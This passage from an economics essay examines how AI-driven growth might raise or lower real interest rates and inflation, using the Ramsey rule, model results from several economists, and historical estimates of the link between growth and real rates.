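Some of AI's upward pressure on interest rates may only offset other forces that would lower them. Auclert and colleagues project that ageing and past increases in inequality will lower rates by about 1.2 percentage points by 2100 if the supply of assets doesn't change. Rachel thinks the natural rate would return to 3% or more only if several forces, such as AI, greater inflation risk and more government borrowing, pushed it up at the same time.

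The rise in interest rates may also be temporary. In a model by Caballero (2026), the interest rate rises while investors are enthusiastic and firms are building new capital. It later falls because the new capital shifts income towards its owners, who save a larger share of it than other people would.

### Why risk keeps the safe rate low

Wachter and Wachter try to work out from the firms' spending how much growth their managers expect. The condition MPK = r + δ implies that if productivity, the z in the textbook formula above, doubles, a firm will want twice as much capital, as long as investors require the same return. Wachter and Wachter treat the $155 billion that the five firms spent in 2022 as just enough to replace the quarter of their $620 billion capital stock that wore out that year. The $2.45 trillion for 2024 to 2027 would replace what wears out and leave the firms with about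 2.7 times as much capital. For the spending to pay off, productivity in the AI sector must also become about 2.7 times as high.

The managers may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter accept that a bubble, or a race in which every firm expects to win, could produce the same spending. Whatever the reason for it, the spending would affect interest rates, at least until the firms had to cut back.

Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate growth after 2030. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500 index of large American companies were 1.06% of the share price. They assume that investors want a real return of about 8%, so dividends have to grow by about 7% a year to provide the rest. They attribute this growth to further booms of the same size, each with a 4% chance of arriving in any year. The 7% estimate is less reliable than the one for 2027 because it depends on an assumed 5-point reward for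 the risk of owning shares (at 3 points, growth would be 5%) and ignores the cash companies return by buying back their own shares. It also describes the AI sector, so the whole economy would grow that fast only once AI made up nearly all of it.

Even in an economy that AI dominates, the rate on a perfectly safe loan rises by only about half a point in their main case, where households have a risk aversion of 3:

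| Risk aversion | Safe real rate without AI | Safe real rate with AI | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90% | 5.85% | 1.95 points |
| 3 | 3.63% | 4.16% | 0.53 points |
| 6 | 3.10% | 3.18% | 0.08 points |

In this calculation, a boom raises consumption by 93% at once. A 4% chance of that adds about 3.7 points a year to expected growth. If the same growth came steadily, the interest rate would rise by about 3.7 points under the Ramsey rule with θ = 1 (the value Wachter and Wachter use).

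Growth that comes in rare jumps has a much weaker effect on interest rates, as does a small chance of explosive growth. A boom nearly halves the value of an extra dollar to households, but booms come in only 4 years out of 100. On average, an extra dollar loses about 2% of its value to them, so with a risk aversion of 1 the rate rises by about 2 percentage points. More cautious households give more weight to the years without a boom. With a risk aversion of 3, they value bonds as if the chance of a boom were about 1%, and the rate rises by only half a point.

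Shares pay best in a boom, when people need the money least, so investors want a higher average return to hold them. The extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 0.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Together, this increase and the half-point rise in the safe rate come to about 3.7 points, the full amount the Ramsey rule would give. Growth has raised the return on wealth as a whole, but most of the rise goes to people who bear the risk that no boom comes.

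The result therefore depends on AI's gains arriving in sudden, unpredictable leaps. Wachter and Wachter say their calculation understates the effect on rates because it leaves out the gradual rise in consumption after each boom. If most of the gains came gradually and investors could foresee them, safe rates would rise by more.

### When only some countries grow faster

Savers can also lend abroad, so a boom in one country affects rates in others. Suppose capital moves freely among a group of countries, the United States produces half of the group's output, and only American growth rises, by 1 percentage point. The group's growth then rises by half a point, and with θ = 1 the real interest rate they share rises by the same amount. That increase is half a point smaller than it would be if Americans had to finance the boom alone, but borrowers in the other countries also pay the higher rate,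 even though their economies aren't growing any faster.

Auclert and colleagues estimate that foreign demand for American assets has lowered the US interest rate by about 0.7 percentage points since 1950. If foreigners supplied unlimited money at a fixed return, as Wachter and Wachter assume when they infer productivity from investment, an American investment boom would not raise rates. This assumption is reasonable for a small country, but the United States borrows too much for it to hold exactly.

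A post on Silicon Continent, a blog about the European economy, warns that Europe could get "r without g", meaning higher interest rates without faster growth. If European firms adopt AI slowly, as they did with earlier information technology, their governments could face higher interest rates without the extra tax revenue that growth brings. The post estimates that each extra percentage point of interest would eventually cost France about 1% of GDP a year and Italy 1.3%. European savers would gain, since they could lend to Americans at better rates.

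Rates need not rise equally in every country. Rachel notes that natural rates can differ between countries when capital doesn't move freely between them. Expected changes in exchange rates can also cause interest rates to differ. If an American boom drives up the dollar and investors expect it to fall back later, they will accept a lower yield on European bonds than on Treasuries.

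## What could lower real rates while growth rises

Besides speeding up growth, AI could make the future look riskier, shift income between people, and create new things to buy. Each of these changes could lower the real rate on safe bonds even as the economy grows faster. In his slides *Panel Discussion on Long-term R*, Bank of England economist Cesa-Bianchi (2026) leaves out productivity and lists five ways AI could push the natural rate down and three ways it could push it up. His overall answer is "it depends". The downward forces differ greatly in size, and most work only under particular conditions.

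### Doubt about how fast the economy will grow

In its simple form, the Ramsey rule treats future consumption as known. When it isn't, households save a little extra in case things go badly. Chow and colleagues give a version of the rule that allows for this:

r = ρ + θg − ½θ²Var

Var is the variance of yearly consumption growth. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures how far growth typically strays from its average, g. The last term lowers the rate because a fall in spending hurts a household more than an equal rise helps it. Suppose a household spends $50,000 now and has even odds of spending $60,000 or $40,000 next year. At θ = 2, an extra dollar next year would be worth 31% less to it than a dollar today if it spends $60,000, and 56% more if it spends $40,000. The average is about 13% more than today, so the household wants to save even though it expects its spending to stay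 the same on average.

In ordinary times, this term hardly matters. If the standard deviation is 2 percentage points and θ is 2, it lowers the rate by 0.08 points. To cancel one point of extra growth, it has to lower the rate by θ points, which requires a variance of 0.02 ÷ θ. Starting from no uncertainty at all, this gives:

| θ | Rise in the real rate from 1 extra point of growth | Standard deviation of growth that cancels it |
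|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 points | 20 points |
| 1 | 1 point | 14 points |
| 2 | 2 points | 10 points |
| 5 | 5 points | 6 points |

If consumption growth averaged 3% with a standard deviation of 10 points, consumption would fall by more than 7% in about one year out of six. American consumption has not fallen that much in any year since the 1930s.

But people who are unsure about AI are mostly unsure where growth will settle, and a wrong guess about the trend does more damage than a bad year. Good and bad years partly offset each other, so yearly swings of 10 points leave average growth over thirty years uncertain by only 1.8 points. Uncertainty of 1.8 points about the trend therefore lowers the yield on a 30-year bond as much as those yearly swings do. At θ = 2, investors who expected 3% growth for thirty years, give or take 1.8 points, would accept the same yield as investors who were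 certain of 2%. For a ten-year bond, the uncertainty about the trend would have to be 3.2 points to have the same effect. Many people who follow AI are probably at least that unsure.

This calculation assumes that growth is as likely to fall short of expectations as to exceed them. If AI will instead either leave growth at 2% or raise it to 4%, with even odds, the 30-year rate is about 6.4% (with θ = 2 and ρ = 1%). That is below the 7% it would be if growth were certain to be 3%, but well above the 5% it would be without AI. Chow and his co-authors show that news always raises the rate if it raises consumption in some futures and lowers it in none. So uncertainty can bring the rate below its old level only if people fear that AI will leave them poorer than they would have been without it.

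Andrews and Farboodi note that, unlike extinction, a disaster in which consumption collapses but bonds still pay makes safe bonds more valuable. At θ = 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to a household whose consumption has halved. Even a 1% yearly chance of such a collapse would lower the safe rate by about 3 percentage points.

Andrews and Farboodi also estimated how much of the fall in bond yields around AI releases came from greater uncertainty, and found that very little did. But their calculation assumes that consumption growth follows a bell curve, so it is not well suited to detecting fear of a rare disaster.

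### Fear of losing a job

An economy can grow smoothly while people in it face large individual risks. If AI puts one accountant out of work and makes another much more productive, total consumption may not change, but both had reason to save beforehand. In a 2026 commentary, the bond manager PIMCO argues that such precautionary saving could lower the natural rate while companies adopt AI. It contrasts AI with the technology boom of the late 1990s, when new technology mostly made workers more productive and incomes rose widely.

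A rough calculation shows how much job risk would offset faster growth. Suppose losing a job to AI permanently cuts a household's consumption by 30%. At θ = 2, an extra dollar is then worth about twice as much to the household. If the yearly chance of such a loss rises by 1 percentage point, the household will accept an interest rate about 1 point lower at θ = 2, or about 0.4 points lower at θ = 1. In both cases, raising the yearly risk by about 2 percentage points would cancel the effect on interest rates of one extra point of growth for those who keep their jobs.

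That is a much smaller change than the swings in total growth above, which makes fear of job loss one of the more plausible reasons for low rates. But most layoffs do far less damage, because people find similar work or receive benefits in the meantime. The risk also has to be new to lower rates, because today's rates already reflect the job risk people faced before AI. People who do lose their jobs also stop saving and start spending their savings.

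### Gains that go to people who save

Rich households save a larger share of their income than other households, so total saving rises when income shifts towards them. *The Saving Glut of the Rich* (Mian, Straub and Sufi, 2020) uses tax records from 1963 to 2019 to trace American households' saving through the financial system. Saving by the richest 1% has risen sharply since the 1980s. The increase was about as large as the inflow of foreign savings that economists call the global saving glut, and it raised demand for safe assets by as much. Baby boomers have begun to retire and spend their savings, but the glut persists, according to a Harvard Magazine article of the same title, so ageing can't fully explain it.

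AI could lower interest rates by shifting income to households that save more. If it shifted 5% of GDP from households that save 5% of their income to households that save 35%, saving would rise by 1.5% of GDP a year. In an economy growing by 3% a year, this would eventually add 50% of GDP to people's wealth, or about 8% of what Americans own now. By Auclert and colleagues' formula, the interest rate would fall by about 0.3 percentage points. In Rachel's scenario of an AI boom, labour's share of income falls by only 1.1 percentage points, which by the same arithmetic would lower the rate by less than 0.1 points.

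Silicon Continent's *r without g* replies to this argument that higher profits also create new assets for the rich to put their savings in. If the 5% of GDP goes to shareholders as profit and investors value it at 20 times a year's earnings, it creates new share wealth worth 100% of GDP. That raises the rate by nearly 0.6 points, more than the extra saving lowers it. If the money goes instead to highly paid engineers and managers, they save more but have no new shares to buy, so the rate falls.

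Profits from AI may not raise the rate if they come from market power. Cesa-Bianchi counts higher markups among the forces that lower the natural rate, because a firm that can charge more by producing less will also invest less. But Auclert and colleagues found that higher profit margins have raised the rate since 1950.

### Caballero's two long-run states

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, builds a model around saving by the owners of capital. Workers own nothing and spend their wages. Capitalists value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it buys, so they keep saving long after they have provided for their own needs. If κ (kappa) is the strength of their taste for wealth, the interest rate is

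r = ρ + growth of capitalists' consumption − κ × capitalists' consumption

The first two terms are the Ramsey rule with θ = 1, and the third is new. Once the economy has settled down, consumption stops growing and capitalists consume exactly the return on their wealth W. The formula then becomes

r = ρ ÷ (1 + κW)

If capitalists have a taste for wealth (κ > 0), the interest rate falls as they get richer. For example, if ρ is 4% and κW is 1, the rate is 2%, and if their wealth then doubles, the rate drops to about 1.3%. If κ = 0, the rate equals ρ however rich they are.

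Normally, owners of capital can't get much richer, because extra machines earn less and less when the number of workers is fixed. But AI capital can do workers' tasks, so firms can expand their machines and their effective workforce together. This keeps the return on capital constant until firms run short of data, electricity or the ability to reorganise. As a result, the economy can settle in either of two states. It can have little capital and a relatively high interest rate, or a lot of capital and very rich owners whose saving keeps the rate low enough for all that capital to be worth holding.

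The economy moves from the first state to the second only if investors overvalue companies for a time. During that period, share prices soar, firms invest heavily and the interest rate rises. If investors lose their optimism too soon, the economy slides back to where it started. If they lose it after firms have built enough capital, share prices fall but the capital remains, and the interest rate settles below its original level. Wages end up higher than before, although workers receive a smaller share of output.

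The model compares a richer economy with a poorer one after both have stopped growing, so it doesn't show that permanently faster growth would come with lower rates. In the first formula above, an extra percentage point of consumption growth still adds a full point to the rate, and rates would fall only if the taste for wealth outweighed that increase.

### Savers who don't own the boom

Maresca's second model, in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), combines fast growth with a safe rate near zero. In the model, some households live on their wages and have no access to risky investments such as shares. When AI threatens their wages, they save as much as they can "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power" (quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*), and their savings drive down the return on safe assets.

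With ρ = 1% and θ = 1, the Ramsey rule gives a safe rate of zero if these households expect their consumption to shrink by 1% a year.

Growth does raise returns in this model, but only for those who can take risks. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, the extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6 percentage points to more than 20. This gap also points to the argument's weakness, because anyone who could borrow at close to 0% and earn 20% on shares would want to. Each new borrower would absorb some of the workers' savings and push up the safe rate. For the rate to stay near zero, shares must be too risky for their owners to borrow more, and workers must be unable to buy them. But many American workers already own shares through their retirement accounts.

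The model also predicts a much weaker effect on the bond yields that investors would see in advance, which fall only slightly at every maturity even if companies adopt AI very quickly. Maresca says that this paper and his earlier one, in which a race to own wealth drives rates up, "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". Much of the difference between their results depends on who can own capital. In the earlier model, every household can buy a claim on the AI economy, so bonds need high yields to attract buyers, whereas in the later one many households can buy only bonds.

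### Cheaper machines

AI might also make equipment cheaper, for example by designing better chips or automating the factories that produce them. If a firm needs ten machines and the price of each falls from $100,000 to $70,000, it has to raise $700,000 instead of $1 million. Firms' demand for savings falls, which lowers the interest rate.

At the lower price, however, the firm will probably want more than ten machines, because each one has to earn less to cover interest and depreciation. How many more it buys depends on how easily machines can replace workers, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. When the price falls by 30% and total output stays the same, the results are:

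| Elasticity of substitution | Change in the number of machines firms want | Change in what those machines cost in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +20% | −16% |
| 1 (the textbook economy) | +43% | none |
| 1.5 | +71% | +20% |

Cheaper machines therefore reduce the demand for savings only if the elasticity is below 1. AI should raise the elasticity, since it lets machines do work that only people could do before. Companies building data centers have not cut their spending as computing became cheaper, although this is mostly because they found a new use for computers.

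Even with an elasticity of 0.5, the effect on interest rates would be tiny. If a country's equipment is worth half a year's GDP, a 16% fall in its value reduces the supply of assets by 8% of GDP. Under the formula above, that lowers the rate by less than 0.05 percentage points. Cesa-Bianchi likewise calls the effect of cheaper capital goods ambiguous and probably small.

Rapid improvement in technology can also make firms delay investment. A company that expects much better chips next year may put off buying, especially if it can't resell the chips it buys now. Andrews and Farboodi note that good news about productivity can lower interest rates this way, because investors hold safe bonds in the meantime. However, spending on data centers suggests that AI firms worry more about being late than about buying too early.

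### New things to buy

An extra dollar is worth less to the rich partly because they have already bought what they want most. New products can restore its value. In the talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell, an economist who studies long-run growth, imagines a society whose only product is horses. A person there could own a million horses and still be worse off than a middle-class American today. Another horse would be almost worthless to that person, but extra money would become valuable again once someone invented the smartphone. Only products that do something really different have this effect, so a loaf of bread twice the usual size would not, because it is just more bread.

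In Trammell's model, people spread their spending over all the products available, so the value of an extra dollar depends on consumption per product. The Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + θ × (growth of consumption − growth of the product range)

If the range of products grows as fast as consumption, growth has no effect on the interest rate, which equals ρ, the rate at which people discount future utility. *New goods and asset prices* (Scanlon 2019) similarly finds that growth in the number of product groups gives people more reason to save and lowers the safe rate.

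But new products existed before AI, which changes the θ we should infer from past interest rates. Suppose that consumption has been growing by 2% a year and the product range by 1%, with ρ at 1% and a real rate of 3%. If we ignored new products, we would infer that θ is 1, but the formula above gives 2. Now suppose AI raises consumption growth to 5%. If the product range grows by 4%, the rate stays at 3%. If AI mostly produces more of what we already have and the range still grows by 1%, the rate rises to 9%, compared with 6% under the ordinary rule. New products weaken AI's effect on interest rates only if AI speeds up the invention of new products about as much as it speeds up production.

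One commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds its argument sound but still expects the value of an extra dollar to fall if growth accelerates. The commenter writes that new goods have "significantly mitigated but not overturned" this tendency in the past. If so, low rates would still be some evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth soon. Another commenter suggests that AI might lengthen people's lives, which would give them more reason to save because they would have more years to pay for.

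New products can also keep measured growth low. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose supply grows by 1% a year. People gradually shift nearly all their spending to music, and measured growth falls towards 1% even though everyone is better off. The real rate would fall too, as the Ramsey rule predicts. A technological revolution of this kind would raise neither measured growth nor interest rates.

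### Keeping up with the neighbours

People may also care less about how much they consume than about how they compare with others. In the extreme case Chow and colleagues describe, satisfaction depends only on the gap between a household's own consumption and the average. If AI makes everyone three times richer, the gap doesn't change, so an extra dollar is worth as much as before. Households therefore have no reason to save less, so growth doesn't affect the interest rate.

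This result is fragile. If households compare themselves with 80% of average consumption instead of all of it, a typical household that spends $50,000 is $10,000 above its benchmark. If everyone's spending doubles, it is $20,000 above. The gap grows as fast as consumption, so the Ramsey rule applies in full. If households instead care about the ratio of their consumption to the average, each percentage point of growth raises the rate by one percentage point, whatever θ is. That is half the usual effect at θ = 2 and the full effect at θ = 1.

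Comparison with others probably matters more when the gains from AI are uneven. A household that expects its neighbours to get rich while it does not has an extra reason to save and to own some of the same assets they do.

### Which of these forces would last

Fear of job loss should fade as people learn how AI affects their pay, and doubt about trend growth should fade as the data come in, though both could last longer than a ten-year bond. Firms that wait for better chips will eventually buy them. A lasting fall in the price of equipment could lower the rate permanently, but only by the tiny amount calculated above.

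Concentrated ownership could hold rates down for much longer, though how long would depend on taxes, inheritance and whether workers come to own shares. New products would lower rates permanently only if the range of products kept expanding at the faster pace, because a single burst of invention raises the value of future spending only once. People will probably keep caring about status, but this would cancel the effect of growth only in the extreme case.

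PIMCO expects low rates in the medium term, while workers are anxious and the extra growth is still to come, whereas Caballero expects them only after the investment boom. AI should therefore lower ten-year real yields relative to thirty-year ones if PIMCO is right, and raise them if Caballero is right.

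## Have fast growth and high real rates gone together?

Economists have tested the link between growth and real interest rates many times, and their results conflict. Those who use a century or more of data mostly find a weak link, or even that rates fell while growth rose. Chow and colleagues, whose data start in the 1980s, find that real rates rise when forecasters expect faster growth, though by less than the Ramsey rule predicts with θ at 1 or 2. Much of the disagreement is about how to measure past real rates. The US Treasury first sold inflation-linked bonds in 1997, so for earlier years economists have to estimate how much inflation lenders expected.

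### Seven centuries of falling rates

The longest record comes from Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2022), in *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates 1311-2022*, who put together the long-term borrowing rates of governments in eight of today's rich countries. Real rates fell by about 1.7 percentage points a century while growth rose:

| Period | Real interest rate | Growth of output | Growth of output per person |
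|---|---|---|---|
| 1318–1500 | 11.17% | 0.14% | 0.31% |
| 1500–1800 | 5.87% | 0.48% | 0.19% |
| 1800–1914 | 3.67% | 2.08% | 1.05% |
| 1914–2021 | 1.14% | 2.99% | 2.18% |

(The last column subtracts population growth from output growth.)

If θ were 1 and nothing else had changed, the rise in growth per person would have raised the real rate by about 2 percentage points, but the rate fell by 10. After filtering out all movements shorter than a century, Rogoff and colleagues estimate a correlation of −0.45 between the real rate and output growth. They find a positive relationship only from the second half of the twentieth century onwards.

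This is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks. Seven centuries contain only about seven independent observations of a century-long trend, and the 90% confidence interval for the correlation, −0.85 to 0.10, includes zero. Early government bonds were also risky, and Spain, France and the States General all defaulted in 1557. Lenders who feared default wanted higher yields. As governments became more reliable and their bonds easier to trade, yields could fall regardless of growth. Rogoff and colleagues suggest both changes as possible causes of the decline.

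The Industrial Revolution is a more awkward case because growth accelerated greatly, yet the main test for sudden shifts in global real rates finds none. But growth per person in the nineteenth century was less than 1 point higher than in the three centuries before. With θ = 1, that would have raised the real rate by less than 1 point, or about half as much as the downward trend lowered it over a century. An effect that small could easily go undetected. The long record is better evidence that other forces can move real rates by much more than an extra point or two of growth would.

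### American rates since 1890

Lunsford and West (2018), in *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of U.S. Safe Real Rates*, compared the real return on safe short-term loans in the United States with more than 30 variables that might explain it. To smooth out booms and recessions, they used ten-year averages and a statistical filter with a similar effect. Growth in GDP per person had almost no relation to the real rate between 1890 and 2016, but the relation was positive when they looked only at 1950 to 2016.

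Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that economists can't attribute to the amount of labour and capital. Lunsford and West found that its growth was negatively correlated with the real rate in both periods, on all three of their measures. AI should raise TFP more than it raises the hours people work, so of their findings, this one fits least well with the idea that AI will raise interest rates. The correlation partly reflects the Depression and the Second World War, when productivity grew quickly and real rates were very low. But real rates also fell between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s, while TFP growth was rising. Lunsford and West leave the explanation to future research.

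Growth in total hours worked did move with the real rate, as theory predicts. The real rate was also lower when more of the population was between 40 and 64, the age at which people save most. In a simple overlapping-generations model, an extra point of growth in hours should have the same effect on the real rate as an extra point of productivity growth, so it is puzzling that the correlation was positive for hours and negative for productivity. Lunsford and West suspect that hours growth moves with the real rate partly because it tracks the age of the population.

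Studies of other countries reach similar conclusions. Hamilton, Harris, Hatzius and West (2016), whose results are summarised in Econbrowser's *What is the new normal for the real interest rate?* (2015), used long-run data for several countries. In most of them, real rates were much higher before the First World War than they have been since. They found little support for the common assumption that long-run growth is the main cause of such changes. *Why So Low for So Long?* (Borio, Disyatat and colleagues, 2017) used data for 19 countries going back to 1870. It found that the usual explanations based on saving and investment, including growth, did not hold up over the full period, and that lasting shifts in real rates tended to coincide with changes in how central banks operated.

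Many economists still think slower growth helped lower rates. Obstfeld (2023), in *Natural and Neutral Real Interest Rates*, lists weaker productivity growth among the causes. Rachel and Smith, in *Are Low Rates Here to Stay*, thought global growth might slow by up to 1 percentage point, and that expectations of this slowdown could explain about 1 percentage point of the fall in real rates. Rachel's later model also gives growth a large role, but it assumes a value for θ, so its results can't show whether the link exists.

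### The trouble with measuring past real rates

Lunsford and West estimate lenders' expected inflation from past inflation. For each year after 1914, they measure how closely inflation tracked the previous year's rate over the preceding 20 years, then use that relationship to project the latest rate forward. Chow and colleagues object that investors look ahead. In September 2023, American inflation was 3.7% and falling quickly. A simple projection would have put the next year's inflation at about the same rate, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. The two methods would give real rates a percentage point apart, as large as the effect of an extra point of growth when θ = 1.

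The error can be much larger in wartime. Prices rose by 20% in 1917, and the lowest real rate from Lunsford and West's method is −17.7%. That figure is accurate only if lenders expected inflation of around 20% to continue, and they may not have. Because the world wars produced the most extreme real rates in the series, such errors have a large influence on any correlation that includes the war years.

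Another problem is that 127 years contain only twelve separate decades. With twelve observations, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With the six or seven decades since 1950, it has to exceed about 0.75. Suppose trend growth typically varies by 0.7 points from decade to decade, θ is 1, and everything else together moves the real rate by 2 points. The true correlation is then 0.33. In a sample of twelve decades, the estimated correlation would usually be statistically insignificant, and about 15% of the time it would be negative.

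The weak results for GDP are therefore consistent with a θ of 1. The negative results for TFP are harder to reconcile with that value because they appear whether or not the wars are included, but they too rest on very few decades.

### Linked bonds and surveys of forecasters

For 14 countries, Chow and his co-authors measure real rates by the yields on inflation-linked bonds. For a larger group of up to 89 countries, they take the yields on ordinary ten-year bonds and subtract the inflation that professional forecasters expected over the same ten years. Neither method projects inflation from the past. The inflation and growth forecasts both come from Consensus Economics, which surveys forecasters several times a year.

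Many of these governments might default, so part of their bond yields is compensation for that risk. Chow and colleagues remove it using the prices of credit default swaps, which insure against default. They calculate the yearly probability of default implied by those prices and subtract it from the yield. This seems to remove too much, because they assume that bondholders get back 60% of their money after a default, which makes the expected loss less than half the probability of default. If insurance costs 1% a year, their method takes more than 2 points off the yield, although 1 point would be about right. However, they report that the results remain positive and significant when they subtract the price of the insurance instead.

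The table gives the rise in the real rate, in percentage points, for each extra point of expected growth. In the Ramsey rule, this number is θ. Standard errors are in brackets, and the true value should usually lie within two standard errors of the estimate.

| Comparison | Linked bonds, GDP growth | Linked bonds, consumption growth | Ordinary bonds, GDP growth | Ordinary bonds, consumption growth |
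|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 (0.08) | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.19 (0.04) | 0.19 (0.04) |
| Changes from one survey to the next | 0.99 (0.26) | 0.50 (0.22) | 0.42 (0.12) | 0.23 (0.09) |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 (0.15) | 0.44 (0.15) | 0.33 (0.16) | 0.28 (0.15) |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 (0.18) | 0.63 (0.14) | 0.89 (0.22) | 0.82 (0.21) |

Chow and his co-authors trust the changes more than the levels, because comparing a country with its own past removes any constant error in its measured real rate. The twelve estimates based on changes average 0.53. None is compatible with a θ of 2, and only three are compatible with a θ of 1.

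The true effect could be larger than these estimates. Forecasters' answers only imperfectly reflect what bond investors expect, and such errors pull the estimates towards zero. If half of the variation in the surveys were noise, the true effect would be about twice the estimate, or slightly more than 1 point.

The effect of growth could also be smaller, because expected growth is the only explanatory variable in the equations. An ageing population, for example, can lower both expected growth and the real rate, which would make the two move together even if growth had no effect of its own. Interest rates in different countries also tend to move together, so the hundreds of observations contain much less information than hundreds of independent observations would. The standard errors allow for correlation over time, but probably not enough for correlation between countries. Changes in expected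 growth account for at most 10% of the variation in changes in real rates.

Patents offer something close to an experiment for separating the effect of growth expectations from other causes. If an unexpected batch of valuable patents makes people expect faster growth, and real rates then rise, ageing can't be the reason. Chow and colleagues described such a test in their 2023 draft, but it was still in progress and they gave no results. Their December 2024 abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), says that higher growth expectations "do indeed cause" higher long-term real rates. Andrews and Farboodi, summarising the June 2026 version, describe only a positive correlation. Without coefficients from the patent test, the surveys remain the main evidence for a causal effect.

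Chow and colleagues also compare yields on inflation-linked bonds with later growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher yields came before faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. This suggests that investors can foresee some changes in growth, but the American series begins only in 1999, so it covers little more than two non-overlapping ten-year periods.

### Other estimates of θ

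*Technological change and the U.S. real interest rate* makes a simpler comparison, relating the real yield on three-month Treasury bills from 1963 to 2008 to growth in patents per worker and to research spending as a share of GDP. The real yield rises with both, and the estimates imply a θ between 0.5 and 1. TFP, by contrast, gives a negative result. One possible reason for the difference is that patents and research come before the productivity gains, and so are closer to what people expect. Another is that the sample leaves out the world wars.

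Evidence from individual households points to a far higher θ than any plausible reading of the cross-country data. Chow and colleagues cite Best and co-authors (2020), who used mortgage borrowers' responses to jumps in the interest rate at certain loan sizes to estimate an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 0.1, which makes θ equal to 10. But people who barely adjust their borrowing when rates change may be inattentive or short of cash, and bond investors are less likely to be either.

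*Does Slower Growth Imply Lower Interest Rates?*, a 2014 San Francisco Fed article by Leduc and Rudebusch, reports that private forecasters had lowered their forecasts of long-run American growth but had not changed their forecasts of the real short-term rate. Leduc and Rudebusch warned that government and Federal Reserve projections might be giving slower growth too much weight. This is a single episode in one country, but it shows that professional forecasters don't always apply the Ramsey rule, even when they make both forecasts themselves.

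### When the central bank moves rates

When a central bank raises the real rate above its natural level, consumption drops at once and can then grow faster from its lower level, as the Ramsey rule requires. But a comparison of interest rates and growth in the same year will show a high rate alongside a slump. A banking crisis that causes a recession can bias the comparison the other way, because the central bank cuts rates as growth falls. The two then move together for reasons unrelated to long-run growth.

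Ten-year averages of short-term rates remove only part of this problem. Suppose trend growth is half a point lower in one decade than in the decade before and θ is 1, so the natural rate is also half a point lower. If the central bank fights inflation for five years of the slower decade by holding the real short rate 2 points above its natural level, that decade's average rises by 1 point, which puts it above the average for the faster decade.

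This affects yields on long-term bonds less, because investors expect central bank policy to return to normal well before the bonds mature. That is a good reason to give the results of Chow and colleagues more weight than studies of short-term rates. It doesn't explain the findings of Rogoff and colleagues, who also use long-term bonds. Default risk and the use of past inflation are more likely to be the problem in their case.

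### Growth under controlled interest rates

Governments can also hold interest rates down. During the world wars, the US government borrowed heavily and inflation rose sharply, yet nominal rates hardly rose. Lunsford and West attribute this to financial repression, in which a government keeps rates low and sells much of its debt to buyers who have little choice but to take it. They think some repression continued after 1951, when the Treasury and the Federal Reserve agreed to let yields move more freely. They could not include it in their analysis because no good measure of it exists.

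Several of the fastest-growing economies in history controlled interest rates. Japan grew by around 10% a year in the 1960s, as did China in the 2000s. Both governments limited the interest that banks could pay on deposits and made it hard for savers to move their money abroad. In some years, Chinese deposits paid less than the rate of inflation. By contrast, the Ramsey rule with θ = 1 and ρ = 1% gives a real rate of 9% if consumption grows by 8% a year.

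At such low rates, more firms want loans than banks can supply, so banks and officials decide who gets them. Firms that miss out often pay much higher rates to informal lenders. The official rate then doesn't balance saving and investment, so we can learn little about θ from it. Countries like these lower the estimates in any large sample. They may be one reason ordinary bonds give only 0.19 in the comparison of levels, since that sample includes many emerging economies. Chow and his co-authors, however, attribute the low figure to errors in measuring inflation expectations and default risk.

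Controls were only part of the reason, however. Chinese households saved a large share of their income in those years, even though it was growing fast and their savings earned almost nothing. People who only wanted to smooth their consumption would have saved less. Many were probably saving for medical bills, housing and old age, and such motives could also keep saving high during an AI boom.

### The effect of one extra point of growth

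The best modern evidence suggests that an extra percentage point of expected long-run growth raises long-term real rates by about half a point. Most estimates lie between 0.2 and 1 point, but the true figure could be slightly above 1 because of errors in the surveys, or close to zero because of factors missing from the equations. The older data can't narrow this range much, but they make a θ of 2 or more look doubtful as a guide to future bond yields, even if it describes how individual households value consumption.

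These estimates also come from small changes in expected growth. When Chow and colleagues compare one survey with the next, they exclude any change larger than half a percentage point. Nobody has observed a rich country in which investors suddenly expected growth to double, let alone reach 30%, and interest rates might not respond proportionally to such a large change.

If it were, growth of 5% instead of 2% would raise the ten-year TIPS yield to about 4.5%, rather than the 6% that θ = 1 implies. To keep the nominal yield from rising, expected inflation would have to fall by 1.6 percentage points, to about 0.7%, so prices could still be rising.

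## When cheaper production lowers inflation, and when it cancels the rise in rates

AI can make many things cheaper without lowering inflation. Inflation is the rise in the average of all prices, so increases in some prices can offset drops in others. In the long run, the central bank determines how far the average falls.

### Cheaper goods and a lower price level

Suppose a haircut costs $30 and a lawyer charges $600 to draft a contract, the price of 20 haircuts. If AI halves the work of drafting a contract, competition should bring its price down to that of 10 haircuts. The contract could fall to $300 while haircuts stay at $30, or it could stay at $600 while haircuts rise to $60. Technology determines the relative price, which is the same in both cases, but the general price level falls in the first case and rises in the second.

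The same is true of the whole economy. Suppose AI cuts the prices of products that account for a tenth of household spending by 20% a year. If all other prices rise by 2%, the average price falls by 0.2%. But inflation could still be 2% if the other prices rose by about 4.4%.

### Wages, productivity and profit margins

A firm's price has to cover its labour costs and leave a margin. Labour costs per unit of output rise when wages go up and fall when workers produce more per hour. For the whole economy, this gives:

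inflation = wage growth − productivity growth + change in profit margins

If wages grow by 4% a year, productivity grows by 2% and margins are steady, inflation is 2%. If AI then raises productivity growth to 4% and nothing else changes, inflation falls to zero. But inflation stays at 2% if wages grow by 6% instead, or if firms raise their prices by 2% a year relative to their costs.

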